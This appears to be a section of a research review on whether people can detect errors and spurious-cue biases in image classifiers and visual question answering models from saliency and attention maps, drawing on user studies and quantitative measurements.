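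But the star was clearly visible in the corner of every woman's picture and absent from every man's. An engineer who looked through the misclassified photographs without heatmaps would very likely have noticed it. Sun and colleagues deliberately avoided a comparative design for the diagnosis, so we can't check this from their study. They did make a comparison for the repair, in which the model averaged 82.95% accuracy after retraining with the developers' corrections to the heatmaps and 79.0% after retraining without them. This supports using the corrections to train the model, but it doesn't show how well people read heatmaps.

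Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, gave 18 practitioners an hour each with a faulty bird classifier. All its training pictures of the Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and the model had learned to rely on the cactus. It had similar faults with other species. The interface offered saliency maps, lists of the features the model used most, and facts about the birds. Two thirds of the participants found faults, and participants identified 3.5 on average, along with ways to fix them.

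Saliency maps were particularly useful for rare errors. The feature lists told participants that the model recognised pine grosbeaks by their red colour, but to find out why it had labelled one American goldfinch a pine grosbeak, they had to look at that picture and its map, which showed a reddish patch produced by the lighting. The lists were quicker for faults that affected many images. Participants combined maps, lists and bird facts as they liked, so the success rate can't be attributed to the maps alone. Also, no participants looked for the faults without the help of explanations.

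Participants' oversights are more relevant to bias. They started from the model's errors and generally didn't consider that it might be right for the wrong reason until the researchers prompted them. Some discovered such a case by accident while investigating something else. Participants also tended to assume that whatever the map highlighted on a correctly classified image was a relevant feature. They would make the same mistake with a VQA model that correctly answered "yellow" while its map highlighted the banana, even if the model had relied on a bias.

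Balayn and colleagues also observed confirmation bias. One participant decided after a few images that the model relied too much on colour, confirmed this by looking at other species, and then stopped without working out which colours caused trouble or looking for other faults. Others formed a theory from very few images and never tested it. Only two of the 18 participants asked how the saliency maps were computed, and none considered that the highlighting might be partly noise.

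Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who knew their model well, also found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in its explanations. Interviews are bad at catching this mistake because an expert asked to explain a map will usually offer an explanation, and an imagined pattern sounds much like a real one until someone tests it on new images.

### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image explanations protect professionals from a biased model. This large randomised study surveyed hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states from April 2022 to January 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the study randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

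The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Physician's Weekly (2023) reports that two of the cases came without AI input, to measure how accurate the clinicians were on their own. Six others came with AI predictions, some from a standard model and some from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased.

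Jabbour and colleagues report that clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with the standard model's predictions and explanations than without AI. With the biased model's predictions, accuracy was 11.3 points lower than without AI, and explanations did not mitigate the drop. The 4.4-point gain isn't evidence that the explanations helped, since it compares clinicians who had both predictions and explanations with clinicians who had neither. The biased model's result is more informative because, if the explanations had revealed the bias, clinicians could have ignored the predictions and done about as well as they did alone.

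This study is stronger evidence than any of the interviews because it has hundreds of participants, a random control group and a bias that the researchers controlled, but it is further from VQA. The clinicians were experts on lungs and hearts, and most people with that training have never built a neural network. The researchers asked them to make diagnoses, not to judge whether the model was biased. Some may have distrusted the model and followed it anyway.

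In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour calls for better tools to explain a model's decisions to clinicians. Communication may be only part of the problem. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested saliency maps without human viewers in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the X-ray, and used this to predict the errors of two classifiers at hospitals in the US and Vietnam. Adding the maps to the model's own confidence never improved the prediction by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

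For one of the classifiers, the relation changed direction. At the hospital that supplied the training data, findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, after accounting for confidence, but in Vietnam they were more often right. A radiologist who had learned to read the maps at the first hospital would have been misled by the same rule in Vietnam. Concentration on the chest is a crude measure, and a radiologist might see more in a map than that, but even an expert can't get information from a map that doesn't contain it.

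### What experts are good for

The interviews are still a good way to find faults in a tool. Six people are often enough, because a fault can come to light when just one of them runs into it. If a confusing feature troubles one user in three, the probability that at least one of six users will run into it is 91% (1 − (2/3)⁶). Two of VisQA's experts felt overwhelmed at first, and the group's complaints about the head statistics gave Jaunet and colleagues something specific to fix. Estimating an accuracy, however, requires many judgements on many images.

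Experts also supply hypotheses. One expert's remark about the layer that links words to objects led to the pruning test for the question about shorts. In the study by Balayn and colleagues, five participants noticed that male and female pine grosbeaks have different colours and proposed splitting them into two classes, a change developers could test. VisQA's experts asked for a way to jump from one case to others with the same question, a similar image or a similar pattern of attention, so that they could check their own ideas by seeing whether a behaviour recurred.

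VisQA is a tool for people who build models, so they are the right participants to evaluate it. If lay workers were confused by 136 matrices, that would show very little about how useful the tool is to model builders.

The experts' results can't be assumed to hold for lay people. A lay user typically sees one heatmap over a photograph, without a two-hour session or access to individual heads, and doesn't know how VQA models usually fail. If the experts scored 75% mainly because they knew how these models fail, lay people given the same maps wouldn't match that score.

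Results from lay people may not apply to experts. Even when Mechanical Turk workers gain nothing from an overlay, an expert may still gain something from a full matrix, or from combining a map with knowledge of the object detector. Experience can also be a hindrance. In the study by Balayn and colleagues, the most experienced participants mostly used the saliency maps they already knew, and three of them found fewer than two faults because they didn't want to look for faults in the model's features. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found only limited evidence on how participants' characteristics, such as expertise, change the maps' effect. Answering this question for VQA would require lay people and experts to judge the same images, with and without the same maps.

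## Experiments with planted biases: whether people notice that a model relies on a false cue

To measure how well people judge bias, researchers need to know which answers really came from a bias. Jaunet and colleagues could identify these only by a rule based on how common the answers were. Researchers who study image classifiers avoid this problem by planting a false cue in the training data, as Sun and colleagues did with the green star. They check that the trained model relies on the cue, then show people the model's heatmaps and test whether they notice this reliance. An image classifier sorts pictures into fixed classes, such as dog breeds, and takes no question, so a planted cue is much easier to control than in VQA.

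### Planting a cue and checking that the model uses it

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe the method in detail in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. One of their classifiers estimates a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of one class, "pre-puberty". A model trained on these images can learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones.

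To find out whether it did, the researchers take X-rays that have no tag and that the model assigns to some other class. They add the tag and count how many X-rays the model now calls "pre-puberty":

spurious score = X-rays that switch to the cue's class ÷ X-rays to which the cue was added

If 180 of 200 switch, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues treated a model as relying on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class they tested.

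When researchers plant a tag as a false cue, they can add or remove it and see whether the model's answer changes, even if the answer was right. This test gives much better evidence of reliance on the cue than a frequency rule, which misses lucky guesses.

Researchers who plant a cue have to test whether the model relies on it, because it may not. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. For one network the caption always named the right class, so the network could have learned to rely on the captions alone. For the others, some or all of the captions were random words. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures without captions and found that all four had relied more on the image than on the caption to recognise cabs. For cucumbers,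 the networks differed in which they relied on more. If the researchers had assumed that the first network relied on its captions, they would have marked people's correct judgements about cabs as mistakes.

### Wolves in the snow

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016) trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 further photographs, it answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

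The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, which were wrong only for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The researchers asked whether the students trusted the classifier, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, a method that varies the input to find which parts of an image a prediction depends on, and answered the same questions.

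| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This change is too large to be chance. On the least favourable reading of the second row, 15 students newly mentioned snow and two stopped mentioning it. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of about 0.002. It's less clear that the explanations caused the whole change. No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and students who hear the same question again may well look harder for an answer. Almost half had thought of snow before seeing any explanation, though all of them also speculated about other patterns.

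The students also never saw a sound classifier. Someone who blames the background whenever a heatmap touches it would have done very well here.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) studied the same problem with lay people and better controls in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers for three experiments, of whom about 240 per experiment, or 30 per condition, passed the screening. In the first experiment, workers studied five photographs of wolves and huskies with a biased model's predictions, then predicted how it would classify seven new ones. They did this three times. Six groups saw heatmaps while studying, each group from a different method, but nobody saw any during the tests. A seventh group studied without maps. An eighth saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the photographs independently of the model, to test whether simply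 having something extra to look at improved people's predictions.

The model was wrong on half of the examples, so workers who just named the animal would have scored about 50%. The table gives the results for the three methods that significantly beat the group without maps. SmoothGrad measures how strongly each pixel affects the model's score, averaged over several noisy copies of the image. The last column comes from another of the three experiments, in which an ordinary model had to tell kit foxes from red foxes.

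| What workers saw while studying | Wolves and huskies, first test | Wolves and huskies, third test | Foxes, third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 55.7% | 62.9% | 58.8% |
| Uninformative map | 53.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 84.1% | 54.1% |
| Occlusion | 71.0% | 78.1% | 55.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 78.0% | 61.4% |

Workers who had seen Grad-CAM maps scored 21 points higher than those who had seen none, and five photographs were enough for most of this gain. Each group made 210 predictions per test, so the margin of error for the difference would be about eight points if all predictions were independent. They were not, so the true margin is larger, but the gain probably still exceeds it. This result is the best evidence that heatmaps can help lay people work out what a biased model is doing.

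Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their data hardly support this. In the first and third tests on wolves and huskies, workers with the uninformative maps scored a point or two lower than workers without maps. In an experiment on classifying leaves, they did slightly better (80.2% against 78.6% in the third test).

None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues argue that this is because a heatmap shows where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was. For the biased model, the location is enough, because a bright patch on snow almost certainly means that the model is using the snow. A bright patch on a fox's ear could mean that it is using the ear's shape, size or colour. The researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps helped less when the regions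 looked more alike. This supports the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the comparison covers only three pairs of classes. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes this study, concludes that such maps are enough to identify biases in simple settings but are ineffective in complex ones.

The workers' task was to predict the model's answers. They probably could not have reached 84% without noticing the snow, but nobody asked them whether a model should use it. The examples were also unusually revealing because half of the model's answers were wrong, and a biased model in ordinary use may make far fewer errors.

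### When a map highlights a cue the model doesn't use

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues included cases in which the model mostly ignored the planted cue. They asked 50 Mechanical Turk workers to judge from saliency maps how important the image and the caption were to a network. Each worker judged one network, either the one whose captions were always right or the one whose captions were all random. For each combination of three classes and two kinds of map, the worker saw four pictures with their maps and rated the importance of the image and of the caption on a ten-point scale.

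Workers using the maps reached the right conclusion 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With six judgements from each of 50 people, the margin of error is about six percentage points even if all the judgements are independent, so the maps could have helped slightly, but not by much.

These workers knew which cue to consider and could plainly see it, so an unknown or hidden cue can't explain the result. They weren't all guessing, either. The two kinds of map never both led people to the right conclusion. For cabs, workers thought the network with reliable captions relied mostly on the caption, but it relied mostly on the picture. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

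Adebayo and colleagues measured this problem in 2022 without human viewers. They compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the planted tag, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. For pictures of dogs with a tag, SmoothGrad maps scored 0.76 when the model relied on the tag and 0.73 when it didn't. Plain gradient maps, which show each pixel's effect without the averaging, scored 0.71 and 0.76, so they matched the ideal slightly better when the model didn't rely on the tag. Maps that are mostly dark may score quite high on this scale whatever they highlight, so the small gap matters more than the high values. For the hand X-rays, SmoothGrad showed a wider gap, with scores of 0.66 when the model relied on the tag and 0.53 when it didn't.

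A tag that is bright in the attention map is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the tag. Researchers can't discover this if they show people only biased models, because every suspicion will be correct. To measure sensitivity to bias, they also need to include unbiased models, just as a test of failure prediction needs both right and wrong answers.

Explanations that map a model's learned concepts separately did better with a known cue. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, asked 125 people whether a black border around a picture had influenced a model's prediction. Each of five groups of 25 used a different explanation method. People detected the border's influence most often with the researchers' own concept-based method. But they rated explanations from two of the older methods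 as clearest, so here too, choosing a method by its ratings would have missed the one that worked best.

### Would you sell this model?

People who inspect a model in practice usually have to decide whether it is good enough to use. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. Participants saw pictures of dogs, each with the model's prediction and a heatmap, and rated whether the model was ready to be sold, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

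One of the models was normal and another had learned to rely on backgrounds. In the biased model's training data, every beagle stood in front of a canyon, every Chihuahua in front of a blue sky, and so on for ten breeds. The researchers had already checked that a bias can be planted this way by training a different network to tell birds from dogs, with birds always on sky and dogs always on bamboo. When shown only the backgrounds, that network still predicted the expected class 97% of the time.

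The average ratings depended heavily on the kind of map:

| Map | Normal model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, participants rated the faulty model at least 1.5 points lower than the normal one. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, they rated it slightly higher. Most participants said the faulty model's maps did not highlight what they expected. Adebayo and colleagues nonetheless stress that participants were uncertain and rejected this model less firmly than the other faulty ones, which they rejected mainly because of wrong labels.

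That conclusion seems to slightly underrate the first two maps. The model that relied on backgrounds probably labelled most of the dogs correctly, because the test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training data, so participants could not have detected the bias from wrong labels. However, every participant saw some kind of map, and an attentive person might have become suspicious of the pasted backgrounds without one. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar objection to a dataset of dogs pasted onto bamboo forests, because the pictures look artificial and this makes it easy to suspect the background.

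People's ratings of whether a model is fit for sale also don't reliably show whether they noticed a bias. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested directly whether knowing what to look for helps. They told one group of participants about possible false cues and did not tell the other. Of the 200 participants, 51 described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. Participants rated normal and faulty dog classifiers on the same kind of scale, using either one of three explanations or predictions alone. The figures are median ratings.

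| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

TCAV calculates how sensitive a class is to a concept someone chose in advance, such as "hospital tag". Only participants who had both TCAV and the warning gave the faulty model a median rating below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people who didn't know about the cue, and that heatmaps didn't work reliably even for those who did.

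The contrast is less sharp in the medians. People with SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty model one point lower than the normal one whether or not they had been warned. People who had been warned but saw only predictions rated the faulty model one point higher, although they had no good reason to prefer it, so a one-point difference between medians may mean very little. The study does show that a warning and a heatmap together weren't enough to make people reject a faulty model.

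The warning probably helped with TCAV because someone who has heard that hospital tags can be a problem knows what a high score for "hospital tag" means. With a heatmap, that person still has to find the tag, notice that it is bright, and decide whether the brightness means anything.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* describes a 2025 user study that also warns participants, this time in the instructions. These explain how a model might learn to recognise wolves by the snow, and participants then look for irrelevant concepts themselves. Their success would show that people can find a kind of fault they have just read about, but it would be weaker evidence that users would think to look for it without the warning.

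### Cues without a place of their own

Many of the students in 2016 and the workers in Colin and colleagues' study discovered the snow cue without any warning. Snow covers a large area, is separate from the animal and has an obvious name. The evidence from human participants suggests that these properties affect whether people notice a cue at least as much as a warning does.

Adebayo and colleagues also planted a cue that lacks these advantages, a slight blur of the background. When a model relied on the blur, SmoothGrad maps for the dog pictures had a similarity of only 0.30 to the ideal map, compared with 0.76 for the tag. Even a perfect map would have highlighted the whole background, so a viewer might conclude that the model was using scenery, such as a canyon or a patch of grass, instead of the blur.

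Sixt and colleagues designed a dataset around this difficulty. It shows two invented animals, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which are made of eight blocks and differ in the position of their legs. The researchers made Stretchies redder than Peekies when the legs were ambiguous, and gave Stretchies rounder blocks when the legs were clear. They then changed one property at a time to measure how much the trained model relied on each. Changing the leg position changed the predicted animal in 41.7% of cases, compared with 7.1% for colour and 3.9% for block shape. Changing the background, which had no connection with the animals, changed the prediction in 2.6% of cases, but in no consistent direction.

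The animal's legs, colour and shape are in the same place, so a heatmap that highlights the animal can't show which of them the model used. Sixt and colleagues therefore left out heatmaps and had 240 people judge which properties mattered to the model, each using one of three other aids. The simplest was a grid of 50 pictures sorted by how certain the model was that each showed a Peeky or a Stretchy. People did better with the grid than with an explanation based on concepts that a program had discovered automatically. Pictures altered to change the model's answer worked about as well as the grid overall, and better for some properties. So more complex explanations may not reveal a colour bias any better than a well-organised set of ordinary predictions.

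The picture someone is inspecting may also lack the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier of sheep and cows that had learned to rely on a red patch in some of its training images. It mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. A Grad-CAM map could not highlight the patch because it wasn't in that picture. Tracing the error to the most influential training images revealed the problem.

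When a false cue always appears in the same place, a model's attention map can highlight that place even in pictures without the cue. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, trains a model to associate a white square in one corner with cars. On pictures without the square, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for an ordinary saliency map. But a user who didn't know about the square would see only a bright patch on an empty corner, and might well take it for noise. The textbook warns that such tools reveal a shortcut only to someone who knows to check for it.

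### A preference for the wrong kind of consistency

To recognise a bias, people must also realise that the model shouldn't be using the cue they have found. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, studied this step with 59 participants and a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. After each verdict, participants saw five other photographs that the AI supposedly treated as similar. The AI had used the background if all five shared the original's background, and had not if the backgrounds varied. Participants then rated how well the AI had performed on a scale from 0 to 100.

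| Feature | Same in all five photographs | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants sensibly preferred an AI that kept track of distance, direction and action. They should also have preferred varied backgrounds, because an AI that relies on the scenery will fail in other settings, but on average they were indifferent. Of the 59 participants, 40 showed no clear preference, 14 preferred the same background and only five preferred variety, even though they had been warned in an instruction video that too much similarity could be a bad sign.

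When distance varied, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same (p = 0.010). This preference was clearest when direction also varied and only the person's action was constant. In these cases the AI appeared to be using the background instead of what mattered, as in shortcut learning. Müller and Klausing suspect that people answered an easier question, whether the background was relevant to the danger, and ignored the background because it wasn't. The general indifference is better supported than the preference, since the preference appeared for only some of the many combinations of features and two of the more complex interactions were barely significant (p = 0.046 and 0.039).

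This task is quite different from reading a heatmap. Nothing in the photographs was highlighted, so participants had to notice what the five had in common. They rated the AI's performance and were not asked whether it was biased. The AI was also imaginary, so no real model relied on the background as the photographs suggested. Still, the result suggests that some viewers might not be concerned about a cue even if a heatmap showed it perfectly.

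### How far this applies to visual question answering

All of these experiments used classifiers or a simulated one. A VQA counterpart of the snow could be a model that answers "tennis" whenever the image contains a green court. The court occupies one region of the image and is easy to name, so a heatmap might well help people notice the bias. But many VQA biases depend on the wording of the question. *Explicit Bias Discovery in Visual Question Answering Models* (Manjunatha, Saini and Davis, 2018) gives the example of questions about the colour of the grass, which models usually answer with "green". As with the yellow banana, a map that highlights the grass would not reveal the bias. A bias towards answering "yes" to questions that begin "Do you see a" may not correspond to any part of the image.

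Manjunatha and colleagues looked for such biases across many cases. They stored the words of each question and answer with labels for the image regions that the attention map highlighted, then used a program to search for recurring combinations. The program could compare cases across the whole database, but a person looking at one map doesn't know what the model answers to similar questions.

Even a correct explanation of one answer is a poor basis for a general claim about the model. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) shows this for a program that judges whether a film review is positive. In one review, the word "memorable" counted strongly towards a positive verdict. Only 3.1% of words at least as positive as "memorable" counted at least as much, so a general rule inferred from that review would have been wrong. This is less of a problem with a husky classifier that follows one simple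 rule, because every new photograph illustrates the same bias. A VQA model may have a different bias for each kind of question, and a user who asks varied questions might see each bias only once or twice.

There appears to be no published controlled experiment in which lay people judged from attention maps whether a VQA model was exploiting a bias. Jaunet and colleagues asked only experts about bias, and Ray and colleagues asked lay people only about correctness. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), 160 lay people assessed VQA systems with or without written explanations, but they rated the systems' competence and saw no attention maps. The success with wolves and huskies makes it plausible that lay people could spot a VQA bias tied to a conspicuous part of the picture, but gives no reason to expect that they could spot a bias in the wording of the question.

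## Measurements of whether the maps contain the information

People may fail to judge a model from its attention maps because they misread the maps, or because the maps don't contain the information they need. Researchers can't easily distinguish these two causes through experiments with participants. A program can help by measuring thousands of maps and checking whether any feature of the maps differs between the model's right and wrong answers.

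Suppose 30% of the maps for right answers have a bright patch on the object the question asks about, and so do 30% of the maps for wrong answers. A viewer who says "right" whenever she sees such a patch will say it equally often for right and wrong answers, so her d′ will be zero. If right and wrong answers produce every kind of map equally often, any rule she applies to the map will give a d′ of zero, however skilled she is.

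Actual measurements rarely establish that much. The maps for right and wrong answers can have the same average and still differ, for instance if the maps for wrong answers are either very good or very bad. The viewer also sees the picture and the question, and the same feature of a map may suggest a right answer to one kind of question and a wrong answer to another.

### What attention weights explain

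Researchers who work on text have disputed whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Neither was consistently true of the models they tested. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and a gradient-based measure of importance averaged about 0.37, where 1 means the same ranking. In one negative review, the model gave a high weight to "waste". They found another set of weights that favoured "was" and left the output unchanged at 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

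A likely reason is that these models mix neighbouring words before applying attention, so the vector for "was" already carries some information about "waste". With a simpler model that kept the words separate, the correlation was about 0.65. Vision-language models also mix their inputs, layer after layer, so a model that puts weight on one image patch may be using information from another.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but disputed Jain and Wallace's argument from alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights of a trained model separately for each text. But a model learns to compute these weights together with everything else, so altered weights that give the same output may be ones no trained model would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even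 if it isn't the only one.

One test of whether learned attention weights are useful outside their own model passed them to a simpler network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 out of 1 with the learned weights and 0.863 with equal weights. It scored 0.700 with weights from a model trained to make the same predictions while attending to other words. So the learned weights picked out useful words, although on one of the four datasets the alternative weights worked just as well. On some tasks, attention hardly mattered. For one set of news articles, forcing all the weights to be equal lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960.

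Neither study tested whether attention indicates that an answer is correct, which is what failure prediction requires. Attention can affect an answer without explaining it, for example when the weighted patch carries information from another patch. Even when attention does explain an answer, it may not show whether the answer is correct, since a model can attend to a green banana and still give the wrong colour.

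Evidence is mixed on whether vision-language models depend on the image regions they attend to. When Mann and colleagues hid the 30% of image patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for one model and 11.3 for another. They did not report the effect of hiding a random 30%, which would presumably also lower accuracy. In *AnswerMap*, deleting the most-attended eighth of the image changed 18.8% of a model's correct answers on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, while deleting a random region of the same size changed 8.2%.

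On GQA, the dataset used for VisQA, the figures were 3.0% for the attended region and 4.5% for a random one. Regions chosen by occlusion changed 18.2% of the GQA answers, so the answers did depend on particular parts of the image, but the attention map didn't identify them. (*AnswerMap* proposes a rival kind of map, and a different choice of attention heads might have done better.)

### Sharp maps and correct answers

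Mann and colleagues tested the common belief that a model is more trustworthy when its attention is sharply focused. They used three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL). Their second paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, covers the same work, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

They described each map with two numbers. The first, spatial entropy, measures how widely the attention is spread:

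entropy = −sum of (weight × ln weight) over all patches

The entropy is about 0.80 for the four-region example from the background section, which has weights of 0.76, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04. It is 1.38 for the nearly even weights of 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24, just below the maximum of 1.39 for four regions. To get the cluster count, the researchers keep only the patches with the most attention, which together hold 30% of the total, and count the separate groups they form. They then subtract one, so a map with a single bright area scores zero.

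Neither entropy nor cluster count was detectably related to correctness. Over 3,090 items, which included questions about objects, counting and spatial relations, the correlation was −0.012 for entropy (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.024) and 0.001 for cluster count (−0.034 to 0.036). Even at the ends of these intervals, neither feature would account for more than about 0.2% of the variation in correctness.

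Pooling questions about whole scenes with questions about single objects could hide a relation between attention and correctness. In a sample of 100 LLaVA failures, about 15% had sharp attention on the right object. Among its correct answers, about 22% had scattered attention, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy. A viewer who knew that scattered maps are normal for such questions might learn something about the model's correctness from a scattered map on a question about a chair.

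The results on POPE make this less likely. Every POPE question is about whether a named object is in the picture, so the question type never varies, but entropy and cluster count still didn't help predict correctness. The table gives the AUROC for several predictors. AUROC is the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

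| What the prediction used | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and cluster count | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Attention maps from all 32 layers | 0.725 | not reported | not reported |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden state at the best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

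Mann and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using 11 features of the attention maps, such as entropy and peakiness at different layers. Its accuracy was between 52% and 55% on the three models, where guessing would give about 50%.

A larger network did better, with an AUROC of 0.725, when given the complete maps from all 32 of LLaVA's layers (18,432 numbers for each answer). So the maps contain some information about correctness. The workers in Ray and colleagues' study had an AUROC of about 0.60 without a map, though they judged a different model on different questions. But the network combined 32 maps after training on many examples, while a person normally sees one map or an average of several.

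The network's task was also harder than a viewer's in one way, because its input showed which positions in the image were bright but didn't include the picture or the question. It couldn't distinguish a bright position on the chair from one on the wall behind it. A program given the map, the picture and the question might find more information in the map.

The hidden states were far more informative for two of the three models. A hidden state is the vector a model computes at a given layer while producing its answer, and a simple classifier trained on this vector could nearly always tell LLaVA's right answers from its wrong ones on POPE. On VQAv2, the successor to the original VQA dataset, however, the hidden-state classifier for PaliGemma scored 0.795, while the model's confidence in its answer scored 0.892. A designer who wants to warn users about errors therefore has at least two options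 that work better than a heatmap's sharpness, but which of them is better depends on the model and the questions.

For one of the counting questions, the map looked right but the answer was wrong. Asked about a picture of three baseball players, LLaVA answered "Four" with 92% confidence, although its attention map showed three separate bright areas. A viewer who counted those areas would have expected LLaVA to answer correctly.

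Entropy measures how sharp a map is, but viewers mainly judge whether the bright area is relevant to the question. In the four-region example, moving the weight of 0.76 from the banana to the window leaves the entropy at 0.80. Mann and colleagues' null result therefore rules out a simple rule like "trust focused maps", but not one that depends on relevance, like "trust maps that focus on the banana". Their models were also small and date from 2023 and 2024. The strongest current models are closed, so outsiders can't extract their attention maps to repeat the test.

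### Attention to the right evidence

To test whether models attend to the relevant evidence, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Seeing but Not Believing*) used a dataset in which people had drawn boxes around the part of each image needed to answer the question. They compared how much attention several models gave to patches inside and outside the boxes in each layer, separately for right and wrong answers.

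The first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image. Deeper layers concentrated on small areas that usually matched the evidence, whether the answer was right or wrong. This fits the nearly equal relevance scores, 0.32 and 0.31, that Ray and colleagues found for right and wrong answers from an older model. In one error, the model attended to the correct text on a product but gave an answer containing "nano receiver", words that aren't in the picture. Liu and colleagues suspect that the words often appeared with the brand name "Logitech" in its training data.

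The paper presents the comparison as curves and doesn't give the share of errors in which the model had found the evidence. Its second experiment gives an indirect indication of that share. The researchers darkened the parts of each image that had received little attention and asked the question again. If a model had found the evidence but failed to use it, making the evidence stand out might correct the answer.

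Accuracy rose for all eight models, by 5.67 percentage points on average. The largest gain was 11.1 points, for a version of LLaVA, but the researchers had trouble extracting that model's attention and used maps from a Qwen model instead. That gain is therefore little evidence of where LLaVA's own attention had been. The Qwen and Gemma models gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points. They had originally been wrong on 27% to 43% of the questions, so most of their errors remained. Some of those errors must have had other causes, or a cause that darkening the background can't fix.

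The choice of layers had a large effect on how well the maps located the evidence. For the smaller Qwen model, a map averaged over all layers ranked a patch with evidence above one without it 68.5% of the time. This rose to 79.5% for an average over the second half of the layers, and to 85.2% for a cleaned-up map from a few selected layers.

Two later studies have conflicting results on whether attention to the evidence differs between right and wrong answers. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared attention to the target region with attention to background areas of the same size. The curves for right and wrong answers stayed close at every layer, and the curve for wrong answers was sometimes higher. But in *Look at Where You Think* (2026), five selected attention heads of a small Qwen model put 22.1% of their image attention on the evidence when the answer was right and 11.0%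 when it was wrong (p = 0.006).

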